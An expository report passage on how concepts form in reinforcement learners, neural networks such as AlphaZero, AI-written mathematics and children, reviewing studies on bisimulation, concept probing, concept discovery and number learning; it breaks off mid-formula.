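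Bisimulation starts with a list of situations and a reward, then merges the situations it can treat as equivalent. Amir and colleagues instead derive the states from the goal, an idea they trace to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we call different objects cups because they all serve the purpose of drinking. Under their theory, it is easy to say how a new goal should change the categories. It is less clear how an agent would get a sufficiently detailed ranking of experiences, and getting that ranking is most of the difficulty for a learning system.

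### When reward is rare

Temporal-difference learning can't begin until the agent has reached a reward by chance. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, an agent choosing at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then every value is zero, every *δ* is zero, and no feature changes. Amir and colleagues describe a rat that must visit several places in order, within certain times, to get food. The rat has to remember which places it has visited and when, but the reward comes too late and too seldom to show which of these facts are worth remembering.

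Curiosity is one remedy, since it rewards the agent for surprises or progress along the way. Another is to give the network something to predict at every step. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, compared seven methods on simulated robots whose input included irrelevant material, such as random numbers or a video playing in the background. One method learned from reward alone. Another, DeepMDP, also learned to predict the next reward and its own next internal state. These are some of the average scores, out of 1,000, with random numbers added to the robot's readings:

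| Task | Reward alone | Reward and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 980 | 995 |
| Running on four legs | 484 | 891 |
| Turning a spinner to a small target | 496 | 926 |
| Hopping on one leg | 12 | 195 |

Learning from reward alone was enough for the easy task, but the network trained this way fell well behind the other on the harder ones. However, both networks used layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's activity within a standard range. Without it, networks trained on reward alone scored higher on four of the six tasks that Luo and colleagues studied closely.

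Five of the seven methods also trained the network to place situations at distances like those of Ferns and colleagues. To test whether this helped it to ignore distractions, the researchers compared the average distance *P* between codes for the same robot position with different distractions, and the average distance *N* between codes for randomly chosen situations:

denoising factor = (*N* − *P*) / (*N* + *P*)

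A network that ignored distractions perfectly would score 1. Training on bisimulation distances alone helped somewhat, but training to predict the next internal state helped more, and adding the distances to that made little difference. So bisimulation is a good definition of what a goal requires, but not an especially good training objective. Prediction, as well as the goal, shapes a successful agent's features.

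### What people still write by hand

A system that learns from reward still depends partly on a person's judgement of what is significant. Lenat had to write rules about extreme cases, coincidences and rare examples. The designer of a reinforcement learner writes a reward, usually to solve a specific problem, as Molinaro and Collins note. The designer often chooses the input as well. Amir and colleagues point out that a chess program typically receives the positions of the pieces, whose turn it is, and whether the king or rook has already moved, a selection that already reflects a judgement about what matters in chess.

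The architecture can contain more of the answer than it seems to. Weber and Triesch gave their network 36 hidden units, exactly enough for one kind of bar in every position, and let only one unit be active at a time. They acknowledge that this suited data with exactly one relevant bar. The network still had to learn which bar was relevant, but not how many relevant bars there were.

Small choices in the reward can also change the categories in unintended ways. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.01 per step whenever the corridor's lamp is red. The lamp never changes during a run, so the bonus can't affect any decision. Yet the first version needs 24 groups instead of 12, because situations with different rewards can't share a group.

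Writing a goal as a reward restricts what the goal can be. According to the reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that this holds only if the designer's preferences satisfy five conditions. One is that, for any two outcomes, the designer either prefers one or is indifferent. Someone who thinks there is no common scale for happiness and justice can't express that view in a reward. A single reward of the usual kind also can't capture some attitudes to risk, such as accepting a lower average to avoid a rare disaster.

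The method still differs from AM. A designer who writes "1 for a win" decides what counts as winning but doesn't need to know which features of a position lead to it, whereas Lenat knew what a prime number was.

### Dreyfus on similarity

Dreyfus's 2007 argument was mainly about programs that need rules for relevance, but the earlier *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) raises a difficulty for networks that learn without such rules. Dreyfus thought well of these networks because experience changes their connections without their having to store and look up particular memories. But he worried that in new cases a network might pick up on similarities that no human would, since any two things are alike in countless ways and different in countless others. When the network then does something unexpected, we could equally say that it has failed to generalise or that it has generalised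 correctly from a category we didn't have in mind.

The corridor example shows why reward doesn't remove the problem. If the lamp in the second version was only ever green or red during training, one network might learn to go left under green and right under anything else, while another might learn to go right under red and left under anything else. Both earn full reward throughout training, but under a blue lamp the first goes right and the second goes left. Nothing in their past rewards favours either choice.

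Dreyfus thinks people generalise alike for three reasons. Their brains have a similar structure. Their bodies lead them to meet things in a similar order and with similar frequency; for example, they notice objects within reach early and often. They also find similar outcomes satisfying. A network without a body has none of these, and in reinforcement learning the researcher decides what counts as success. Dreyfus concludes that the odds against such a network sorting situations as we do are "overwhelming".

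Training on human data partly answers Dreyfus's objection. Human bodies and interests have already selected what people photograph and write about, so a network trained on those photographs or sentences can pick up some of our categories second-hand. One unit in the scene network, for example, came to respond to airplanes without a label for them. But the match is incomplete, since image classifiers also seem to rely on textures that people ignore. The objection still applies where the data allow several ways of generalising, though the odds that a network will generalise as people do now look much better than Dreyfus thought.

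### Learned judgements of interest

Human data may also help a system judge what is worth exploring in an area nobody has written rules for, which AM could not do. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model for this, on the grounds that its training text already reflects what people find interesting. The model selects tasks that seem both learnable and worthwhile for another agent to practise. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes new tasks as computer code. It then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and decides whether the new task is different enough to be worth adding.

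In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) tested whether such a model shares people's judgement, using Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Mathematicians had singled out some theorems by marking them as main results, putting them on lists or giving them names. Gangloff showed a language model only the statement of each theorem and asked how significant mathematicians would consider it. In pairs of theorems from the same field, one singled out and one not, the model ranked the singled-out theorem higher 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

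This is some evidence against Dreyfus, because a system without a body agreed fairly well with human judgements that nobody had trained it to match. It is weaker evidence that the system judges as people do. A simple formula did slightly better, at 78% to 83%, using measurements such as the length of the statement and the number of layers of earlier results beneath the proof. But the formula could use the proof, and when Gangloff also showed the proof to the language model, the model matched or beat the formula. The model's advantage was on curated lists, apparently because it knew which results people teach and survey. Such knowledge helps little with a concept that nobody has seen before. Someone had also judged every theorem in Mathlib worth including, whereas most of what an exploring program produces is worthless.

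Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, instead use feedback from a goal to shape how their system, FERMAT, judges which concepts are interesting. FERMAT builds new mathematical concepts from old ones much as AM did, for example by fixing one of a concept's variables or by requiring that some number with a certain property exists. A short program scores how interesting each concept is, and the scores guide what FERMAT develops next. A language model writes many such scoring programs. FERMAT tries each one, keeps those that lead to the most reward, and has the language model write new versions of them. It also periodically extracts useful pieces of the successful programs for later ones to reuse.

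The resulting scores led to more discoveries in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written ones did. So feedback can produce the formula for what is interesting, which Lenat had to write himself for AM. People still wrote FERMAT's nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, and they chose its goal, which was to reach concepts on a list of well-known ones. FERMAT receives a reward of 1 for each concept on that list and nothing for any other, even a good one.

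## Machine concepts that people did not already have

FERMAT's rewards can't show whether it ever produced a concept that people lacked. Chess offers a better test because people have studied the game for centuries and left a large record of their play, which gives researchers a fair idea of what people already know. Programs have also played better than any person since the late 1990s, so people may still have something to learn from them.

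Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without any data from human play. It combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and it usually produces better move probabilities than the network's own. Training then adjusts the network to match the search's probabilities and the results of the games.

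### Human concepts in AlphaZero's layers

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's neural network for concepts that chess players would recognise. They defined each concept, such as king safety or whether a player still has both bishops, as a formula that gives a number for any position. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for evaluating positions, and the researchers wrote 116 others. They trained linear probes for each concept on every layer of the network at many checkpoints, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

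For many concepts, the probes did badly until around training step 32,000 of a million. After that point in training, accuracy rose steeply across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 main layers and levelled off in the later ones. The raw input and the untrained network both gave low scores, so training must have made the information easier to read.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from a few concepts. Material (the total value of each side's pieces) and space helped the prediction at training step 2,000. King safety, mobility and threats helped only after step 8,000, and became much more important from step 32,000. After about 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces settled close to the ones beginners learn, with a queen worth far more than a knight.

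AlphaZero learned its basic openings within a short period of training. For the first 25,000 steps, the network rated all 20 possible first moves about equally. By step 60,000, it favoured the popular ones. When White began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, for example, the network's combined probability for four standard replies rose from 20% to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed concepts such as material and mobility before it could recognise a good opening. The timing fits this explanation, but they did not test it by interfering with the concepts during training.

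AlphaZero narrowed its range of first moves in chess as it trained, whereas people seem to have widened theirs over time. AlphaZero started with 20 equally likely first moves and ended with a spread equivalent to about seven equally likely ones. In recorded human games, the spread grew from the equivalent of 1.3 moves before 1800 to 3.7 at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is uneven because the human records come mostly from experts, while AlphaZero's include its time as a beginner.

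In an earlier version of the paper (2021), McGrath and colleagues report that concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run. However, preferences between good moves could differ completely between runs. In one well-known opening, Black has two replies that experts consider equally good. Two of four training runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while the other two runs strongly favoured the second reply.

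These probes show only that the information is present in the network. Their mistakes suggest that AlphaZero's version of a concept can differ from the human formula. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such exchanges because its search follows them to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network's evaluation has to account for the next few moves.

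Some human concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's internal activity as it improved. The accuracy of predictions of Stockfish's score for threats rose and then fell, and after 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material became harder to predict from the later layers. When McGrath and colleagues split the network's activity into recurring patterns without using human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

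### Finding a concept without a label

Probes can't find a concept that nobody can label. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead used AlphaZero's choices to find concepts. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task and contains nothing irrelevant. This is looser than this report's definition, because the concept only has to help with one kind of task.

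They began with two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other (by 75 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players), and kept positions where the two disagreed about the best move. These positions were likely to depend on something AlphaZero had learned late. In each one, the search had produced a line of play that AlphaZero chose and others that it rejected. The researchers then looked for a direction in a layer's activity that separated the two. They wanted the list of numbers *v* that makes

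Σ|*v*ᵢ| as small as possible, with *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the layer's activity *t* moves into the chosen line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. The dot means multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results. Keeping the sum of the sizes small sets most of the numbers in *v* to zero, so the concept involves as few units as possible. (A list of zeros would also satisfy the inequality, so in practice the calculation needs a minimum gap.)

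Suppose a layer has three units. Their activities at two points on the chosen line are (2, 5, 1) and (1, 6, 1), and at the same points on the rejected line they are (1, 3, 1) and (3, 4, 1). Only the second unit is higher on the chosen line both times, so *v* = (0, 1, 0) separates the lines, giving the chosen line 5 against 3 at the first point and 6 against 4 at the second. The main layer that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 units, and they compared each chosen line with several rejected ones to make an accidental match less likely. When AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

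A vector could fit a single position by coincidence, so Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same vector separated the chosen line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes. A vector with prototypes groups cases together, as a concept should.

### Teaching another network

Next, the researchers tested whether another network, the student, could learn each concept. The student was the latest checkpoint of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. This requirement alone eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

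Students trained on a concept's prototypes improved much more on unseen prototypes than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play. But the students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably useful for chess in general.

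### Comparing with human games

To find out whether a concept was new to people, Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. In the main layer they searched, the network's activity varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games. AlphaZero's positions themselves were no more varied than the human ones, with 728 independent directions compared with 730.

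They then tried to rebuild each concept's vector from the *k* main directions in each set of games:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if the result was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both this test and the teaching test.

The novelty score is relative, so a concept can pass even if it appears in human games, as long as AlphaZero's games express it better. The score also measures how AlphaZero's network responds to positions people reached, which may not include everything the players considered. For example, a grandmaster can know an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

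### Four grandmasters

Finally, Schut and colleagues tried to teach 13 of the concepts to four of the world's best players. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the researchers thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part. Each player studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles on their own, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words.

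| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

(For the fourth player, Schut and colleagues give an improvement of 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.)

Scores rose for eight of the concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but their figures imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. Chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the gain, but the evidence would be weaker than the reported error suggests.

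The gain is hard to interpret because the experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters. Some student networks trained on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated puzzles before taking the second test. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player might start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they point out that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since they divided the puzzles at random and each player saw very few. Kramnik had already helped to analyse AlphaZero's play for McGrath's study, so not every player was new to it.

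An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, which isn't quite the same as finding a good move or understanding the concept. In their written comments on the final puzzles, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. Some of these choices may reflect a different goal. AlphaZero assumes that its opponent will play perfectly, and it gains nothing by winning quickly. People get tired and run short of time, so they often prefer a safer move or one that a human opponent will find difficult.

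The method also finds only concepts that lie along a single direction in a layer's activity, so it may miss some, but this doesn't count against the ones it found. More seriously, the researchers didn't show that AlphaZero uses the new directions. Schut and colleagues did test this for known strategic themes by pushing the network's activity towards a theme's vector, and AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme. By the strict definition, this makes the known themes good candidates for representations, but the new concepts would need the same test.

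### Where human concepts fade

If a network's later layers hold concepts that people lack, human concepts might be harder to find there. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found this pattern in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They tested six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and outposts for knights. Their best method recognised the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

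They also tested whether the concepts survived in unfamiliar positions. In Chess960, a variant of chess, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless but the strategic principles still apply. Strong players chose and labelled 240 positions from such games, 40 for each concept. These are the accuracies for sparse vectors similar to those of Schut and colleagues:

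| Concept | Trained and tested on standard chess | Trained on standard, tested on shuffled | Trained and tested on shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 68.7% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
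| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop on shuffled positions as 10% to 20%, but across their three methods it ranges from about 1 to 12 percentage points. They conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The model's play partly supports this, since it falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960. The probes are weaker evidence, because a vector fitted to standard positions may transfer badly even if the network has a general concept. Training on shuffled positions should have fixed that and didn't, but the same 240 positions had to serve for both training and testing.

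Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper layers "alien", which goes further than their evidence. A layer can lose information about knight outposts because the move is nearly selected and the information is no longer useful. The layer could also keep the information in a form that these probes can't detect. McGrath and colleagues considered whether AlphaZero's later layers mainly select moves or compute features outside the researchers' list. Only the second would involve concepts that people lack, and probing for human concepts can't show which explanation is correct.

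Shuffled positions would also be a good test of AlphaZero's new concepts. Schut and colleagues studied only standard chess, so a concept vector could pass all their tests and still depend on arrangements that standard openings tend to produce.

### New concepts or exceptions to old rules

Grandmasters called some of AlphaZero's ideas "something new" and "not natural". In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then brought it back to e3. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, whereas White would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

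Players already know about each part of this plan (provoking weaknesses, exposed kings and giving up a queen), although they rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the discovered concepts often combine known ones in ways that break the usual principles. They suspect that the rules of thumb human players learn, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, affect what those players notice. AlphaZero never learned those rules, so it may apply the same concepts more flexibly.

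If so, only the knowledge of when to apply old concepts is new, and Fodor accepted in his original argument that people can learn new combinations. But an exception to a rule still requires a way to tell exceptional positions from ordinary ones. In the bishop puzzle, the difference is easy to describe in familiar terms because it depends on one pawn. It is much harder to describe what this puzzle has in common with the others in its group. In another, White advances a pawn next to its own king to open up the position. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards, so something may have carried over, but Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the examples isn't obvious.

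To describe the concept, they measured how strongly it was related to known ones, and found links with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such links don't show that the concept is made of those parts. A better test would measure how well a combination of known concepts predicts which positions belong to the group. If it predicted them almost perfectly, the concept would be a new combination of known ones. If even a flexible combination failed on new positions, but the group still helped a student play better, the case for a genuinely new distinction would be much stronger.

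### New ideas in AI-written mathematics

Mathematics raises a similar question, because a proof can settle a famous problem without introducing a new concept. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. One paper concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis puts all the important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. A mathematician in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) thought that such a proof would win a person an instant Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

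The originality of the ideas is less clear. The proof uses a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by excluding those with certain factors, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. The paper also describes a proof about whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. The problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable formula to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The new proof doesn't need such a formula, which is a change of approach but not necessarily a new concept.

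Some of the creativity lay in finding new uses for known techniques. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a favourite trick in the solutions to two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer was stunned and called the solutions "deeply creative". Like AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre, they used familiar parts in an unfamiliar setting.

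The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more willing to talk of new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects that mathematicians will be able to do all sorts of new things with the "clever new ideas" in these papers once they understand them. That would be good evidence of new concepts, but people had hardly begun the work it depends on.

In November, Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which shows that a proof's length is a poor guide to how many ideas it contains.

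Counting solved problems also misses much of what mathematicians do. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem from his own work that took only a few pages to prove once he had the preliminaries right. In such cases, the hard part is finding the right way to set up the subject. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, adds that mathematicians have to work out which conjectures are worth making. OpenAI's model worked on problems people had already posed, so its results show little about whether it could set up a subject or identify conjectures worth making.

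None of these mathematicians points to a new definition that came from an AI-written proof and that others have started to use. The new sieve is a candidate. Leech and colleagues report that four other papers in the release cite the zeta-function result, and that at least one later paper builds on it. But a mathematician can use a theorem without using the ideas in its proof. The case for calling the sieve a new concept would be stronger if people used it to solve problems unrelated to the zeta function.

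## How children acquire concepts, compared with networks

A child who learns to count gains a concept that is new to her but familiar to the adults around her, whereas people search AlphaZero for concepts that are new to humans. Psychologists have studied closely how children acquire concepts for decades. They can't record the activity of every neuron in a child's brain, so they rely on what children look at, sort, hand over and say.

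Children's categories of plants, animals and objects develop in much the same order as those of a small network. Number is harder to explain with such a network, because children memorise the number words long before they know what most of them mean.

### Broad categories before fine ones

Infants tell animals from furniture at around seven to nine months, but they don't tell fish from birds, or chairs from tables, until later. In *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2007) base this order on experiments by Jean Mandler, Sabina Pauen and others, who controlled for how alike the objects looked.

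Two other findings seem to contradict it. Three-month-olds who have seen many photographs of cats treat a new cat as familiar but a horse as new. Children also say "dog" before "animal" or "labrador". Rogers and McClelland answer that the three-month-olds may have picked up what the pictures had in common during the experiment, since the effect appears only when the animals within a category look alike and the two categories look different. Children start naming things after they have separated dogs from other animals, so they needn't learn the words in the same order as the concepts. Pythia's hidden layers likewise separated singular from plural before its output did.

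Their model is a network that David Rumelhart devised. It receives an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", and has to switch on the right completions, here "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". It learned to separate plants from animals before it learned to separate trees from flowers, as deep linear networks do when the broad patterns are the strongest.

Some dementia patients lose these distinctions in roughly the reverse order. McClelland and Rogers (2003), in *The Parallel Distributed Processing Approach to Semantic Cognition*, describe a patient who named a drawing of a swan correctly in September 1991, called it a bird six months later, and called it an animal a year after that.

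### Properties that vary together

Rogers and McClelland attribute the order to what they call coherent covariation. Feathers, wings and flying tend to occur in the same animals, so corrections about them add up, as they did for general rules in Hinton's family trees. Only the canary sings, so early corrections about singing largely cancel out.

They tested this with 16 made-up items. Each item had six properties, and each property belonged to exactly four items, so all the properties were equally common. Half of the properties came in bundles, so any four items that shared one bundled property also shared two others. The rest were scattered across the items. The network grouped the items by the bundled properties and learned those properties much sooner than the scattered ones, which frequency alone can't explain.

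The same mechanism may account for some strange mistakes. When children see a photograph of an echidna with no visible feet, they may say that it can move "because it has feet", even though they agree that they can't see any. A version of the network made a similar error about pine trees. After 150 corrections on this point, it still predicted that pines had leaves, because they shared so many other properties with plants that did.

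Broad categories don't always come first, however. Four-year-olds treat animals and plants as more or less unrelated, while ten-year-olds count both as living things. Rogers and McClelland reproduced this kind of reorganisation by making a network output surface properties such as colour every time, and other properties only when queried. The network first grouped the sunfish, the daisy and the canary together because all three are yellow, but later regrouped the items into plants and animals. The properties a learner sees most often can therefore shape its early categories more than the properties that occur together most reliably. This may partly explain why studies of language models disagree about whether general or specific features come first.

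### The case for innate theories

Many psychologists think that children organise categories around simple theories of cause and effect, and that these theories grow from innate principles about particular domains, such as living things. They point out that similarity can't explain how children categorise things until we know which properties count. If stripes count enough, for example, a zebra is very similar to a barber's pole. Children seem to know which properties count. In one experiment, they were more likely to apply a new fact to objects of the same colour if they thought the objects were food, and to objects of the same shape if they thought the objects were toys.

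Rogers and McClelland got a network to do something similar without giving it a theory. In its training data, size correlated with other properties among plants, and brightness correlated with other properties among animals. The network then grouped new "plants" by size and new "animals" by brightness. Experience can therefore teach a learner to weigh properties differently in different domains.

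Rogers and McClelland's answer is weaker for an experiment by Frank Keil, in which children heard about a raccoon that ended up looking like a skunk. The youngest tended to call it a skunk however it had changed. Older children tended to do so only if the change seemed biological, such as the effect of an injection early in life, and not if someone had painted on a stripe. Rogers and McClelland suggest that a network with a memory for earlier events could learn this distinction from costumes, stories and tadpoles. They didn't build such a network, but they cite a simpler one that learned to keep track of objects behind a screen.

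The model also doesn't explain where its basic concepts come from, because its programmers gave it ready-made units for "canary", "can" and "fly". The psychologist Susan Carey complains in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011) that research on category learning rarely explains the origin of the features it uses. Those features need explaining too, since "lays eggs" is hardly a simpler idea than "bird".

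Carey argues that infants start with core cognition, innate systems for representing objects, agents and small or approximate numbers. By two months, infants have seen things disappear behind other things thousands of times but have rarely seen a solid object go into a container. Yet they develop expectations about both at the same age. If they were learning from statistics, they should acquire these expectations in a more piecemeal way. Newborn chicks also represent objects, which shows that evolution can build in such an ability, though not that it did so in people.

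The point about timing counts against learning each regularity separately, but it counts less strongly against a network with shared hidden units, which extends what it learns about one case to similar cases. Someone would still have to show such a network acquiring the concept of an object from simpler perceptual features. Carey said in *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (2011) that the learning models her critics favoured had not yet done this for any part of core cognition.

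The two sides disagree less than their labels suggest. Rogers and McClelland accept that evolution may have shaped perception to divide the world into objects. Their network also has built-in structure, though none of it is specific to animals or plants. It starts with small weights, so it represents all items almost alike at first, and errors about every kind of property pass through one shared layer.

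### How children learn to count

The standard test is called give-a-number. The experimenter puts out a pile of toys, such as ten fish, and asks, "Can you give me two fish?" A child who knows only "one" hands over one fish when asked for one, and some larger number when asked for anything else. Carey and Barner (2019), in *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations*, review what this and related tests show about children, mostly in the United States:

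| Approximate age | What children can do |
|---|---|
| Just over 2 | Recite the numbers to about "ten", without knowing what they mean |
| 2 to 3½ | Give one object on request, then two, then three and sometimes four |
| 3½ to 4 | Count out any number in the list they know |
| 5 | Share out 15 sweets among three people, count one share, and say how many the others have |
| 5½ | Understand that every number has a next one, so numbers never end |

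The second stage is slow. According to Carey, children who have learned "one" take another seven to nine months to learn "two", although they can recite both words throughout. A child who knows only "one" on this test also knows only "one" on other tests, so the delay isn't just due to difficulty handing over fish.

### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey's explanation starts from what infants can already do. They can keep track of up to three objects at once. If they see three go into a box, they search until they have found all three, but with four or more their performance collapses. They can also judge the approximate size of larger collections, though not well enough to tell ten from eleven. Language adds distinctions such as singular and plural, but none of these systems can represent exactly ten.

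To get from there to numbers, the child uses what Carey calls Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. She first learns a set of symbols whose only meaning is their relation to one another, then gradually fills in the rest. For number, the process has four steps:

1. The child memorises "one, two, three, four…" as a list. The words are placeholders, with no more numerical meaning than "a, b, c, d".
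2. She learns the first few words separately. "Two" goes with a stored model of a pair, and she applies the word to any collection she can match with it, item for item.
3. She notices that these words are also the first words in her list, and that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object.
4. She concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list, so "seven" means one more than "six".

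Some of the best evidence concerns the second step. Some dialects of Slovenian have a special grammatical form for exactly two things. Children who grow up with this form learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks it, although both groups get a similar amount of practice at counting. Another experiment counts against the idea that children attach each number word to an approximate quantity. Sixty children who had recently learned to count out collections practised picking the picture with ten animals. They mastered the practice pictures, but when the animals and arrangements were new, they were right only 52% of the time when choosing between ten and twenty, and 50% when choosing between ten and thirty.

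The fourth step now looks less like a single moment of insight. About half of the children who have just learned to count out any number still can't say that adding one to a collection of four makes five. Carey and Barner leave open whether these children have understood something new about number or only learned another routine that gives the right answer.

### Does bootstrapping assume what it explains?

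A child apparently has to be able to think "one more than" already before she can conclude that each number word means one more than the last. That thought contains much of what the account was supposed to explain. Fodor would say that she is only finding out which words go with an idea she had all along. Carey describes a related objection by the psychologists Lance Rips and Susan Hespos, who argue that if a process leads from the old concepts to the new ones, there must be a way to map one set onto the other and so translate between them.

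Carey replies that bootstrapping constructs a new language rather than translating into an old one. Before learning to count, the child has no symbol for "one more than". When she sees another object go into a box, she adds an item to her mental model of the contents, but the idea of adding one exists only in how she updates the model. Counting gives her symbols for that idea. Carey therefore accepts that the numerical content "does not come from nowhere", but denies that the child could have stated it beforehand.

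This answers the charge of circularity, provided that following a procedure is different from having a concept of it. NETtalk and the modular addition network make that distinction plausible, since each followed a learning rule without representing it. The reply does less to explain why the child draws the right conclusion. What she knows about "one", "two" and "three" is equally consistent with every later number word meaning "a lot", which is roughly how she has used those later words for a year or more. Carey says that the child checks her guess against further experience, but something must have suggested the guess to begin with.

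Spelke (2011), in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?*, also doubts the account. As Carey describes the alternative, children might combine their systems for small and approximate numbers directly, without the count list. Carey objects that adults with neither a count list nor a tally system, such as speakers of Pirahã in the Amazon, don't seem to arrive at exact large numbers. In *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017), Spelke still denies that counting is central, and the question remains open.

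Unlike children, Lenat's program AM had no number words to recite and reached numbers by starting from collections of equal size. Computer models of children's learning usually start with more than a child's experience. Carey and Barner mention models that build the whole numbers from a count list, representations of sets, a form of logic, and examples that pair words with quantities, but say much work remains to match these models to how children develop.

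### A network trained on one child's experience

Researchers can compare children and networks more directly by giving a network some of what a child saw and heard. The main source is SAYCam, a set of recordings from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for one or two hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221 hours of recordings for child S, 141 for child A and 137 for child Y.

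In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from child S, paired with transcripts of what adults said to the child. That is about five days' experience for a child who is awake for twelve hours a day. One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment. For frame *i*, the loss is

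*L* = −log( *e*^(*s*ᵢᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*s*ᵢⱼ/*τ*) )

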